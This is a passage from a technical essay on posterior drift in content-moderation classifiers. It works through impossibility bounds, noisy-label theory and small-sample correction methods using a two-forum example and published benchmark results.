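A method that learns from the news site's labels and the forum's unlabelled posts receives the same input whether the forum is A or B, so it must produce the same rule. The old rule errs on 12.4% of posts on forum B, where it is optimal, and on 50.4% on forum A. For each contested kind of post, either verdict is right on one forum and wrong on the other, and a wrong verdict raises the error rate by the same amount on both. Any rule's excess errors on the two forums therefore add up to at least 38 points. The old rule has 38 on A and none on B, and reversing its contested verdicts swaps those figures. Tossing a coin for each contested post gives 19 on each forum, and no rule can guarantee a lower figure on both.

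The operator cannot measure the damage either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who knew the source perfectly and the exact mix of target content could work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if that knowledge also determined the target posterior. The paper also proposes a practical estimator. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source posts above it equals the classifier's source accuracy, then uses the share of target posts above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy. On the paper's benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Here the estimate would be 82% for both forums, because the posts and scores are the same as on the news site, but the true accuracies are 49.6% and 87.6%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that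 their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts.

Automatic drift alarms have the same limitation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that an unlabelled stream can reveal a change in the content, whether or not the posterior also changes, but not a change in the posterior alone. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that use no labels rely on the assumption that the content and the posterior often change together.

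### When the posts do change

A change in the unlabelled posts doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose half the posts on an old site are harmful, and a certain swear word appears in 80% of harmful posts and 40% of harmless ones. A post with the word is then harmful with probability .67, and one without it with probability .25, so the old rule flags the word. On a new site, the share of posts with the word drops from 60% to 44%. Under covariate shift, those two probabilities stay the same, so the old rule is still the best one, with an error of 28.7%. Under label shift, the word is as common as before within each class, but only 10% of posts are harmful, and the posterior for the word falls to .18. The old rule is then wrong on 38% of posts, while flagging nothing would be wrong on 10%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled posts exactly. Garg and colleagues make the same argument with two overlapping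 bell curves.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved limits of this kind for every algorithm that has no target labels. They showed that even under covariate shift, learning can fail unless the content is similar in both settings and a single classifier does well in both. They also studied reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target's content. For some pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

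The standard guarantees for moving a classifier have the same gap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that they bound the target error by the sum of the source error, a measure of how much the content differs, and a term that usually takes some target labels to estimate. In a well-known version, this last term is the lowest sum of errors that a single rule can achieve across the two settings. For the news site and forum A, the source error is 18% and the content difference is zero, but the best single rule errs on 46% of posts on the news site and 12.4% on the forum, so the last term is 58.4 points.

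### Labels that come after the text

In some tasks, unlabelled text carries information about the labels. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) attribute this to whether the label or the text came first. A reviewer who dislikes a film writes a negative review, so the opinion shapes the text, and patterns across many reviews may help to separate the opinions. When annotators label a finished text, the process that produced it need not reveal anything about how they judge it. Jin and colleagues compared this prediction with more than 100 published results on learning from extra unlabelled data and about 30 on adaptation, and found them consistent.

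Moderation mostly belongs to the second type. A platform can change its instructions to moderators overnight without changing what people have already posted. The separation is only approximate. Jin and colleagues note that it can fail when the person who produces the input knows the person who will respond to it, and forum members do learn what their moderators tolerate. A rise in swearing after a rule change might therefore be a sign that the forum now allows it, or that angrier people have joined.

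### The source's labels as noisy target labels

The two-forum comparison gives a limit for one pair of targets. In *Label Noise*, Zhu and colleagues derive a general one by treating each source label as a noisy version of the label the target would have given. Their central quantity is the *relative signal strength* of a piece of content. With two labels it is

M(x) = max{ (η_S(x) − 1/2) / (η_T(x) − 1/2), 0 }.

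For ordinary disagreement on forum A, this is (−.45)/(−.48) = .94, so the source labels are nearly as informative as the forum's own. For direct threats it is 1. For swearing the ratio is .20/(−.40) = −.5, and the formula replaces it with 0. Reclaimed slurs and coded attacks also get 0 because the source and target posteriors lie on opposite sides of 1/2.

A source posterior can be close to the target posterior and still have no relative signal. If the target posterior is .55, a source posterior of .45 has strength 0 because it gives the wrong verdict. A source posterior of .95 gives the right verdict and has strength 9, although it is four times as far from the target.

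With K possible labels, the measure takes the lead of the source's most probable label over each alternative, divides it by the corresponding lead in the target, and keeps the smallest ratio. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the target gives the second of three labels a probability of 1, while the source gives the three labels probabilities of .3, .6 and .1. In the source, the second label leads the first by .3 and the third by .5. Both leads are 1 in the target, so the strength is .3.

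Now consider all pairs of settings in which at most a share ε of the content has a strength of κ or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method of learning from n source labels, there are such pairs on which its expected excess error is at least

((K − 1)/K) · ε + c / (κ√n),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n. The first term is the two-forum argument with K forums. The proof puts the whole share ε on a single post to which the source's labellers always give label 1, and draws the correct target label at random from the K possibilities. Neither the posts nor the source labels contain any information about the draw, so the learner picks the correct label with probability 1/K. The second term covers the rest of the content. The source labels point the right way there, but a weaker signal takes more labels to learn.

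The matching upper bound is for the simplest method there is. The developer treats the source labels as if they were target labels and chooses, from some family of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them. If the family contains the source's optimal rule, the expected excess error is at most

ε + (a term of the order of √(V/n) / κ),

up to logarithmic factors, where V measures how rich the family is. This second term can be large in practice. For a linear classifier on embeddings of 768 numbers, with κ = .9, the explicit version of the bound exceeds 100% at a million labels and takes about a billion to fall to 5 points. The comparison between the two bounds is therefore most informative about an operator who has practically unlimited source labels.

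### Thirty, thirty-eight and sixty points

On forum A, three of the five kinds have zero strength, so ε = .6. With two possible labels, no method can guarantee less than .5 × .6 = 30 points of excess error across all targets with that much zero-signal content. Training on the source labels has a ceiling of about 60 points. The actual excess is lower, at 38, because the forum's moderators are not unanimous. If every contested post had a target posterior of 0 or 1, the old rule would add the full 60. The 30-point floor is higher than the 19 points for forums A and B because it allows for targets whose moderators all agree.

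The floor limits what a method can guarantee, but a lucky guess can do better on a particular forum. Flagging only threats would leave forum A with 10 points of excess error. But without labels the operator cannot tell whether the forum is A or B, and on forum B the same rule would add 28 points.

Ignoring the drift is close to optimal in this worst-case sense because any departure from the source's verdicts that helps on one possible target hurts on another. Zhu and colleagues call the gap between their bounds small, which is true with ten labels, where the bounds are .9ε and ε. With only two verdicts, the upper bound is twice the lower bound, and the difference between 30 and 60 points is considerable for a forum. The gap arises because the lower bound allows for a learner that can identify content with a weak signal and guess at random there. Ordinary training lacks the information to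 do this, so the classifier follows the source even where the source is wrong.

A rule that is wrong on every contested post can still be within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee, because without target labels even the best guarantee is poor. The factor-of-two result is therefore no evidence that the old rule is any good. The operator also can't calculate the guarantee, since finding ε requires knowing where the target's verdicts differ.

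### Wrong labels that do little harm

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that crowd workers sorted into ten categories. They converted each picture into numbers with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the workers' labels without correcting for labelling mistakes. The classifier was right on 98.65% to 98.80% of test pictures when trained on single workers' labels, and on 98.69% when trained on the majority label. When it was trained on the workers' worst labels, 40.21% of which were wrong, accuracy was still 95.71%, compared with 99.25% after training on correct labels. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 categories, accuracy was 83.17%, about nine points higher than the best of the specialised methods they compared.

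Most of the wrong labels did little harm because the correct label usually remained the most likely one for a given kind of picture. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4% of pictures, even in the worst set. They got this estimate by training one classifier on the noisy labels and another on the correct ones, so an operator without target labels could not repeat it.

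In a further test, this protection ended abruptly. The researchers replaced a growing share of the correct CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones chosen at random. Accuracy was 99.11% with half the labels wrong and 95.50% with 80% wrong, then fell to 10.13% at 90% and 0.92% at 95%. With ten categories, the right label is no longer more common than each wrong one once 90% of labels are wrong. The pictures were the same throughout, so no one could have predicted the collapse from them. When mistakes depended on the content of the picture, accuracy fell earlier, to 74.67% with half the labels wrong.

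The method also depends on not retraining the network that processes the images. With a smaller version of DINOv2 and the worst labels, a linear classifier reached 91.14%, but retraining the whole network on the same labels reduced this to 67.42%.

These results are encouraging for an operator whose source labellers are careless, but much less so for one whose labellers share a bias about reclaimed slurs. The workers who sorted the pictures could also spread their mistakes over nine wrong categories. Moderation often has only two verdicts, so the protection that comes from spreading mistakes out ends when 50% of labels are wrong. On forum A, 60% of content has no signal, about fifteen times the highest estimate for the photographs.

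### Assumptions that would escape the bound

An operator can do better than the bound by ruling out some possible targets in advance. Assuming covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine the target posterior, provided the source covers the target's content. Scott's assumption that the ranking is unchanged doesn't determine the posterior, but it lets the operator choose which posts to review. The operator cannot confirm any of these assumptions from the unlabelled posts.

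Another option is to learn from many labelled sites how sites tend to differ. Infinitely many combinations of posts and labels fit the same unlabelled target data, but *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the right combination can still be recovered if there are enough labelled source sites, the sites differ in only a few respects, and those differences affect the content sufficiently. The theorem also needs a suitable representation of the content, which takes further assumptions to learn. The method looks for the combination of known differences that reproduces the target's content.

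The main obstacle to using the method in moderation is that it needs a trace of the label, meaning features of the content that the label helps to cause. If moderators judge finished posts, there may be no such features. Ng and colleagues tested the method on pictures of the same objects in different styles, and on one of the two benchmarks it beat the best earlier method by about a point on average. These tests do not involve reversed verdicts, because a sketch of a horse is still labelled a horse.

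The operator can also give up a worst-case guarantee and consider which targets are likely. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assign probabilities to the possible settings and look for the learner with the lowest average error. They assume covariate shift, where the uncertainty is about content the source doesn't cover, but the same averaging works for posterior drift. Suppose the company has read the forum's rules and thinks forum A is four times as likely as forum B. Keeping the old rule then has an expected excess error of 0.8 × 38 = 30.4 points, compared with 0.2 × 38 = 7.6 points for reversing the contested verdicts.

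This gain comes entirely from what the company knew about the forum beforehand. (*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves a related benefit from telling the classifier which setting it is in.) Since both forums would produce the same posts, even a million unlabelled ones leave the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of forum A. If a moderator labels one post with swearing harmless, the odds rise to 36 to 1, because that label has a probability of .90 on forum A and .10 on forum B.

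## Correcting the old rule with a small labelled sample

A single label can help a lot when there are only two possible forums, but an operator usually faces many more possibilities. Suppose the owner of the community forum pays its moderators to label 300 recent posts. If posts came in five kinds, each kind would get about 60 labels. The majority verdict would almost certainly be right for all five, and the owner could discard the old classifier. Real posts are more varied. A linear classifier on 768-number embeddings has more coefficients than the owner has labels, so training on the 300 posts alone would probably give a poor result.

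Statisticians have looked for corrections that keep most of what the old classifier learned and use the new labels to estimate only a few numbers. Each correction assumes something about how the two settings differ. A wrong assumption can cause *negative transfer*, where the classifier does worse on the target than one trained without the source data.

### Adding a correction to the old score

Maity and colleagues assume that the target's log-odds equal the source's log-odds plus a weighted sum of a few features:

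log-odds_T(x) = log-odds_S(x) + b₁ · u₁(x) + … + b_k · u_k(x).

The operator chooses the features u and estimates their weights b from the 300 labelled posts. To do this, the operator runs the old classifier on the posts and converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The operator then fits a logistic regression that predicts the moderators' labels from the chosen features and the old log-odds, with the coefficient on the old log-odds fixed at 1. To classify a new post, the operator adds the fitted correction to its old log-odds and flags the post if the sum is above zero, meaning a probability above 1/2.

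The simplest correction is an intercept, which moves every post's log-odds by the same constant, as label shift does. This isn't enough on the forum, because it doesn't change how the posts are ranked. With plenty of labels, logistic regression would give an intercept of about −1.09, which makes the predicted share of harmful posts match the true share. The corrected rule flags both threats and reclaimed slurs and is wrong on 34.4% of posts. Any intercept between −2.94 and −1.39 would flag only threats and be wrong on 22.4%, but logistic regression fits probabilities rather than minimizing the number of errors. An operator who can only move a threshold would therefore do better to choose it by counting errors on the labelled posts.

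Suppose the operator now adds two indicators, each equal to 1 if its description fits and 0 otherwise. The first marks rude words without an attack (swearing and reclaimed slurs), and the second marks an attack without rude words (coded attacks). Neither applies to direct threats, which are assumed to contain abusive language. The fitted weights are about −2.9 for the first indicator and +1.95 for the second.

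| Kind of post | Source log-odds | Target log-odds | Posterior with intercept only | Posterior with two indicators | True η_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | −2.94 | −3.89 | .02 | .05 | .02 |
| Untargeted swearing | .85 | −2.20 | .44 | .12 | .10 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 1.39 | −1.39 | .57 | .18 | .20 |
| Coded attacks | −.85 | 1.10 | .13 | .75 | .75 |
| Direct threats | 2.94 | 2.94 | .86 | .95 | .95 |

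With two indicators, the probabilities are slightly off for some kinds, but every verdict is right, so the error falls to the minimum of 12.4%. The 300 labels are enough to fit both weights. The weight for coded attacks has a standard error of about 0.3 and would have to be off by 1.1 to change the verdict.

Choosing the right features matters more than estimating their weights precisely. If an operator notices only the problem with reclaimed slurs and adds an indicator for them alone, the classifier still gets 38.4% of posts wrong, which is barely better than switching it off.

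Maity and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most of the order of

(r_S · √(log n_T) + √(k / n_T))^(1 + α),

where r_S is the typical error in the estimated source posterior, k is the number of features, n_T is the number of target labels and α is the margin exponent (larger when fewer posts are borderline). With two features and 300 labels, √(k / n_T) is about .08. If α = 1, halving the part of the excess error that comes from the correction takes only about twice as many target labels. Nearest neighbours in ten dimensions needed 64 times as many. But if the operator lets the correction depend on all 768 numbers of an embedding, √(k / n_T) is 1.6 and the bound is useless.

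The other term, r_S, may be the larger problem. If we know only that the source posterior varies smoothly in ten dimensions, r_S is about .32 even with a million source labels, ignoring constants. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better under these assumptions. Neural network scores can also be badly calibrated. If the old classifier scores some harmless swearing at .70 and some at .999, one weight cannot correct both. Adding the old log-odds as a feature lets the regression shrink all the scores towards 1/2, which helps if the overconfidence is uniform.

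Correcting the source model can make it less accurate when no correction is needed. Extra source labels cannot establish that the target is the same as the source, so the uncertainty from the small target sample remains. In simulations with 2,000 source labels and 100 target labels, the uncorrected source model was slightly more accurate than the corrected one when the two settings were very similar, but less accurate once they differed more.

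### Mortality in the UK Biobank

In the method's main test on real data, Maity and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict which participants would die within ten years. The source was 233,810 people who described themselves as White, and the target was 10,699 who described themselves as Asian. Fewer than 3% of each group died. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with 34 predictors and their 561 pairwise interactions to the White participants, then kept the interaction coefficients and refitted the 34 main coefficients to the Asian participants.

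*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a model classifies correctly. For Asian participants, it was .728 with the unadjusted source model, .701 with a model trained only on Asian participants, and .745 with the adjusted model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, it was .671 for the unadjusted model, .664 for the model trained only on Asian participants, and .761 for the adjusted model.

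After the adjustment, the random forest caught 82% of deaths instead of 50%, but it classified 70% of survivors correctly instead of 84%. Lowering the threshold on the old forest would probably have done much the same, because the probability that the forest ranked a randomly chosen person who died above a randomly chosen survivor was .814 both before and after the adjustment. For logistic regression, that probability rose from .769 to .773. The reported detection rates for Asian participants are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a test group containing about 50 deaths. If so, the logistic model's improvement from 68% to 74% means it caught three more deaths.

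The study shows that a correction can outperform both the old model and a new one. But it is weak evidence for moderation, where an operator may have 300 labels instead of 10,699, and where labels are more open to dispute than a record of whether someone died.

### A separate threshold for each group of posts

On the forum, the only additional feature needed is whether a post contains rude words. Among posts that do, the source posteriors are .70 for swearing, .80 for reclaimed slurs and .95 for threats. The forum wants to flag only the threats, so any threshold between .80 and .95 works. Among posts without rude words, the source posteriors are .05 for ordinary disagreement and .30 for coded attacks, so any threshold between .05 and .30 flags only the coded attacks. Together, the two thresholds reproduce the forum's optimal rule. The single ranking failed because it placed swearing above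 coded attacks, and using a separate threshold for each group avoids comparing the two.

Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, give a general version. They assume that a decision tree divides the content into a few cells, and that within each cell the source posterior is approximately a function g of the target posterior. If z is the target posterior, the function must satisfy

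(g(z) − g(1/2)) / (z − 1/2) ≥ φ, for some φ > 0 and every z other than 1/2.

Posts that the target would flag then have source posteriors above g(1/2), and the rest fall below it. This cutoff can differ from cell to cell. The algorithm estimates the source posterior from nearby source posts, then uses the target labels to choose the division into cells and the cutoffs that give the fewest errors. The operator does not have to specify in advance which feature matters, as long as it is available to the tree.

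One of their examples has a close parallel in moderation. A medical database records people as at risk only if they have tested positive. Many people at risk were never tested, so the source posterior is too low. A platform whose labels come from user reports has the same problem if it treats every unreported post as harmless. Suppose each harmful post has a 50% chance of being reported if it is in the site's main language but only a 10% chance if it is in another, and reviewers confirm every correct report. The correct cutoff on the source posterior is then .25 in the main language and .05 in the other. An operator could estimate both cutoffs by having moderators label a random sample of posts, reported or not.

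Reeve and colleagues say that the error falls more slowly under their flexible assumptions than under stricter ones. Each additional cell also needs its own target labels. With 300 posts, a platform could realistically use a few cells, but a large one could not set a separate cutoff for every language and topic.

### Moving the boundary

Wang and Ning adjust the decision boundary rather than the probabilities. They assume that shifting or rotating the source's boundary brings it close to the target's. The operator chooses the type of movement, and the target labels determine its size.

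In a simple geometric version of the forum example, each post has two scores, one for rudeness and one for hostility towards the community, each either 0 or 1. Ordinary disagreement is at (0, 0), swearing and reclaimed slurs are at (1, 0), coded attacks are at (0, 1) and threats are at (1, 1). The news site's rule flags posts with rudeness above 1/2 and the forum's rule flags posts with hostility above 1/2, so the old boundary is a vertical line and the new one is horizontal. Rotating the old boundary by 90 degrees around the point (1/2, 1/2) turns the old rule into the new one, and any angle between 45 and 135 degrees gives the right verdicts. Shifting the vertical line left or right does not help, because the shifted rule can only flag everything, flag nothing or give the same verdicts as the old rule.

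The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide gap between the classes, on the source labels.
2. Split the target sample at random into two halves. On one half, find the movement of the old boundary that gives the fewest errors.
3. On the same half, train a new support vector machine that ignores the source.
4. On the other half, count the errors of the old rule, the moved rule and the new rule, and keep the best.

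Step 2 has to count actual errors. Wang and Ning warn that the smooth substitutes that make most training fast can lead to the wrong boundary here. Counting is practical because the search covers only a few numbers, such as one angle.

For the moved rule, the excess error is of the order of

e_S + δ^κ + (p · log n_T / n_T)^((1 + α)/(2 + α)).

Here e_S comes from errors in the source's estimated boundary, and p is the number of quantities that describe the movement. δ is the distance between the target's boundary and the best moved boundary, and the exponent κ is larger when few clear-cut posts lie near the target's boundary. If we ignore constants, the last term is about .07 with 300 labels, one angle and α = 1. More labels reduce this term but not δ^κ. If the forum's boundary has a different shape from the news site's, shifting and rotating will not remove the difference.

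The method doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses only the old verdicts and where they change. But it needs a space in which the change in policy is a simple movement. A rotation takes one angle in two dimensions, but a general rotation takes 294,528 in 768 dimensions, so someone would first have to reduce the posts to a few meaningful measurements, such as rudeness and hostility. Wang and Ning acknowledge that practitioners will find it hard to know the right type of movement, and suggest trying simple ones first and comparing them on test data.

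The simulations used 2,000 source labels and, in most cases, 400 target labels. In most settings, the method beat its competitors, including those of Maity and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues. The target's boundary was a shifted or rotated copy of the source's, with a little noise added in one case, so the main assumption was almost guaranteed to hold. Accuracy fell when the boundary moved so far that nearly all the target's content belonged to one class.

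In a test on real data, Wang and Ning used data on 15,992 people from a US population survey to learn a rule predicting whose earnings a high-school diploma would raise, then adapted it to 180 people from a job programme. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated value of the adapted rule was 1.72, against .31 for the old rule and −.58 for one trained on the 180 alone. A sample of 180 fits a forum's budget better than the Biobank study's sample does, but this is only one comparison, and the paper gives no margin of error.

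### Keeping the old rule for close calls

If the operator has no idea how the meaning of harm has changed, none of these corrections has an obvious starting point. For this case, Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023) propose Transfer Around Boundary in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*. The operator estimates the target posterior from the target labels alone, then classifies a post by that estimate if it is at least τ away from 1/2, and by the old rule otherwise. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a τ between .5/√n_T and 1/√n_T, or about .03 to .06 for n_T = 300 target labels.

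The method limits the damage from bad source labels, because a wrong verdict on a borderline post adds little excess error. If the forum had another kind of post with a target posterior of .55, and the sample contained 60 of them, the majority label would give the wrong verdict about 18% of the time. With τ = .05, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 8% if the old rule gets this kind right, and rises to about 45% if it gets it wrong. Either way, a wrong verdict adds only 10 percentage points of error on such posts. On the forum's original five kinds, 60 labels per kind would decide nearly every verdict, so the method would find the optimal rule with almost no help from the news site.

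To describe when the source does help, Fan and colleagues define an *ambiguity level* ε(z). Let s be the source posterior's distance from 1/2 if it is on the same side as the target posterior, and zero otherwise. A post counts as ambiguous if s is at most C · |η_T − 1/2|^γ, meaning that the source is wrong or its signal is too weak. The ambiguity level is an upper limit on

the average over all target posts of |η_T − 1/2|, counting only ambiguous posts with |η_T − 1/2| ≤ z.

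For the forum's five kinds of post, this average is zero when z is below .25. Coded attacks raise it to .05 at z = .25, reclaimed slurs to .11 at z = .30, and swearing to .19 at z = .40. The final figure is half of the old rule's 38 points of excess error because the definition leaves out a factor of 2. The contested posts are therefore not close calls on the forum, and a reasonable set of target labels can correct the old rule on them.

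The error bound is of the order of the smaller of two quantities, plus a term that is usually negligible:

ξ + ε(2τ) and τ^(1 + α).

Here ξ is the error of the source classifier on posts where the source signal is strong and correct. The second quantity is roughly the error that the target labels would allow on their own. The source improves on it only if two conditions hold. There must be enough source labels:

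n_S must be much larger than n_T^((2γβ + d)/(2β + d)).

This condition inverts the exchange rate from Cai and Wei's model of agreeing verdicts. With 300 target labels, smoothness β = 1 and ten dimensions, the right-hand side is 300 for γ = 1 and about 13,400 for γ = 5. An operator with a million source labels easily meets this condition. The other condition requires ε(z) to be much smaller than z^(1 + α) when z is small, which means the source must be right, with a strong enough signal, on almost all of the target's borderline posts.

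That condition fails for one of the simplest changes of policy. Suppose a site raises the severity at which it removes insults and changes nothing else. Posts just below the new cutoff now count as harmless, but the old rule still flags them all. It is wrong about all the borderline posts on one side of the boundary, however many source labels it learned from. Moving the threshold would fix this. Fan and colleagues suggest a future version of their method that first uses the target labels to find a new threshold for the source score. They conjecture that this would add an error of order (log n_T / n_T)^((1 + α)/(2 + α)).

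To be reliable, the method also needs an estimate of the target posterior that is usually within τ of the truth. With 300 labels in ten dimensions, the nearest-neighbour version would average about three posts at a time, far too few. The theory would then require a τ above 1/2, so the method would always follow the old rule. A logistic regression on a few features is more realistic. For logistic models with s relevant features out of d, the source helps if the angle between the two sets of coefficients is much smaller than √(s · log d / n_T). With 10 relevant features out of 768 and 300 labels, this bound is about 27 degrees, ignoring constants, whereas the news site and the forum are 90 degrees apart in the plane of rudeness and hostility.

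In simulations with 200 target labels and 1,000 source labels, the researchers reversed the source labels on a growing share of the content. The method beat training on the target alone when that share was small and stayed close to it when the share was large. Training on pooled data performed much worse as the share grew.

### When to stop using the source

Pooling the two sets of labels is the most obvious approach, and Chen and Feng explain why it can go wrong in some places and not in others. If both sites have the same mix of posts and the source receives a share u of the total weight, the pooled labels for a given kind of post lean towards harmful or harmless according to the sign of

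(1 − u) · (2η_T − 1) + u · (2η_S − 1).

For reclaimed slurs on the forum, the pooled lean is (1 − u) · (−.60) + u · .60, where u is the news site's share of the total weight, so the verdict switches to the news site's once u exceeds 1/2. For coded attacks it switches at .56, and for swearing at .67. If the owner pools 300 forum posts with a million news-site posts and weights every post equally, u is .9997 and all three verdicts are wrong. To keep all three right, each news-site label must have less than .0003 times the weight of a forum label. Even then, the pooled lean can be weak. At u = .45 it is −.06 for reclaimed slurs, compared with −.60 on the forum alone. The low weight also reduces the news site's contribution on threats, where its labels would have been useful.

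Reweighting cannot make full use of source data whose labels are reversed. For a class of such problems, Chen and Feng compare reweighted support vector machines with a rule that reverses the source's labels. When the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the reweighted machines' worst-case error is exponentially larger, although both errors shrink towards zero as the samples grow. The corrections described earlier can handle reversal. In Maity and colleagues' model, the operator can reverse every verdict by including the old log-odds as a feature with a weight of −2. In Wang and Ning's model, rotating a straight boundary by 180 degrees does the same.

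An operator can guard against negative transfer by testing the repaired rule on labels that were not used in the repair. Step 4 of Wang and Ning's algorithm is such a test. It adds a term of order n_T^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)) to their bound, or about .02 for 300 labels and α = 1, and halves the sample available for fitting. On the forum, the moved rule's error of 12.4%, measured on 150 posts, has a standard error of 2.7 points. The test would easily reject the old rule, with its error of 50.4%, but could not reliably distinguish two repairs whose errors differ by two points.

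Chen and Feng prove a stronger guarantee for a related procedure. It accepts the source-assisted classifier only if target labels support its classifications outside a narrow band around the estimated boundary, and otherwise uses a classifier trained on the target alone. For a class of targets with straight boundaries, its error is within a logarithmic factor of what target-only training achieves, whatever the source looks like. They do not have an efficient way to run the check as the proof describes it. Their simulations used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the target sample, and kept the source only if the held-out loss improved by more than .01. With 50 target labels and 1,000 source labels, this rule used the source heavily when the boundaries were aligned. When the source's boundary was rotated by 135 degrees, it dropped the source in all 100 runs of one experiment.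 Simple pooling did better than this rule when the two settings were identical.

### What a moderation team has to supply

The repairs that use a few features require someone to know which features matter. When the drift comes from a rewritten policy, it is sensible to start by comparing the old and new texts. That comparison will not show whether the old labellers penalised swearing more than their instructions required, or whether they missed coded language. An operator can look for such patterns by reading the labelled posts that the old rule got wrong.

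Naming a feature is also easier than measuring it. A word list can find rude language, but finding attacks without rude words is close to the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. If a detector finds only 60% of the forum's coded attacks, with no false alarms, the error of the two-indicator rule rises from 12.4% to 16.4%. The rule with separate thresholds needs only the word list, because the news site's scores already separate coded attacks from ordinary disagreement. If the old classifier had scored both at .05, changing the thresholds would not help.

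Rare harms are a more serious difficulty. In the example, each kind makes up a fifth of all posts, but if coded attacks were only 1%, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, and one sample in twenty would contain none. In the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, only 0.29% were hateful, so a random sample of 300 would have a 42% chance of containing no hate. The safeguard against negative transfer fails too, because a held-out half of 150 tweets would contain no hateful ones about two times in three, and a classifier that flagged nothing would then have a perfect record. With Transfer Around Boundary, a model trained on 300 almost uniformly harmless posts will give nearly everything a low probability, far from 1/2, and so will override the old classifier even on threats that the old classifier recognised correctly.

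The operator can look for harmful posts where the old scores are high. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, 300 tweets from the top 3.2% of scores would include about 14 hateful ones. But the repairs depend most on examples of harm that the old classifier misses, and only about one tweet in 670 is hateful in the remaining 96.8%, so finding ten would take about 6,700 labels. Moderators who know the current coded phrases can search for them, and experiments on buying labels for hate-speech classifiers have compared other ways of choosing posts.

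Choosing posts by their text does not bias Maity and colleagues' regression, as long as the correction has the right form, because each post's posterior stays the same. It does distort the error counts in Wang and Ning's method and in any final comparison of rules, so the operator must weight each labelled post in those counts by the number of posts it represents. Choosing posts because users reported them is riskier, since a report may depend on information the classifier doesn't use, such as who wrote the post.

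Content that never appeared on the old site is as much of a problem here as it was for Scott's threshold. The guarantees of Maity and colleagues and of Wang and Ning do not cover it. Fan and colleagues allow for such content by treating the source as uninformative about it, so only target labels can determine how to classify it. The operator has to detect such posts separately, because a neural network will score a newly coined insult just as it scores a familiar one.

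## Hate-speech classifiers moved between datasets with different definitions

Unlike the news site and the community forum, real datasets usually differ in both posts and labels, which makes the damage from posterior drift hard to measure. Researchers usually train a classifier on one public collection of labelled posts and test it on another. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one on OLID, a set of English tweets, and tested it on the English part of MLMA, another set of tweets. Its score fell from .795 to .431. On MLMA's French and Arabic tweets it fell further, to .366 and .254. Changing the dataset therefore lowered the score by .364, and changing the language lowered it by another .065 for French and .177 for Arabic.

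### What OLID and MLMA count as offensive

*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) introduced OLID, a dataset of about 14,000 tweets. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) gives OLID's definition of offensive text as "inappropriate language, insults, or threats", so swearing at nobody in particular counts. The labellers also noted whether each offensive tweet had a target and, if so, whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. According to *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025), half of the tweets came from searches for political keywords, because political talk tends to contain more offensive language, and half from searches for other keywords. About a third of the training tweets are offensive.

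Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019) built MLMA, the dataset in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, by searching for tweets with words about identity and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label about 13,000 "potentially derogatory" ones in three languages. Workers could give a tweet one or more of six labels: normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful. To match OLID's two labels, Ren and colleagues counted a tweet as inoffensive only if "normal" was its sole label. Under this rule, a tweet labelled only "disrespectful" counts as offensive, and 88.2% of the English tweets are offensive.

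The score is *macro-F1*. For each class, precision is the share of posts the classifier put there that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's posts that it found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. The inoffensive tweets are only 12% of English MLMA but determine half of the score.

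Ren and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards. They suggest that MLMA contains a lot of indirect discrimination without swear words, while the emphasis in OLID's labels is on profanity and insults. If so, the classifier would miss much of what is labelled offensive in MLMA, as the news site's classifier misses coded attacks. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

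### What the drop measures

Let e_S(x) be the probability that the old rule is wrong about post x by the source's standards, and e_T(x) the same by the target's. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the post's share of each dataset. The rise in the error rate is then

Σ p_S(x) · [e_T(x) − e_S(x)] + Σ [p_T(x) − p_S(x)] · e_T(x).

The left-hand sum is the effect of drift on the old posts, and the right-hand sum is the effect of having different posts. A cross-dataset test measures only their total. Between the news site and the forum, the right-hand sum is zero, so drift causes the whole rise. For OLID and MLMA, someone would have to relabel a sample of OLID's tweets by MLMA's standards to find out how much of the total is due to drift.

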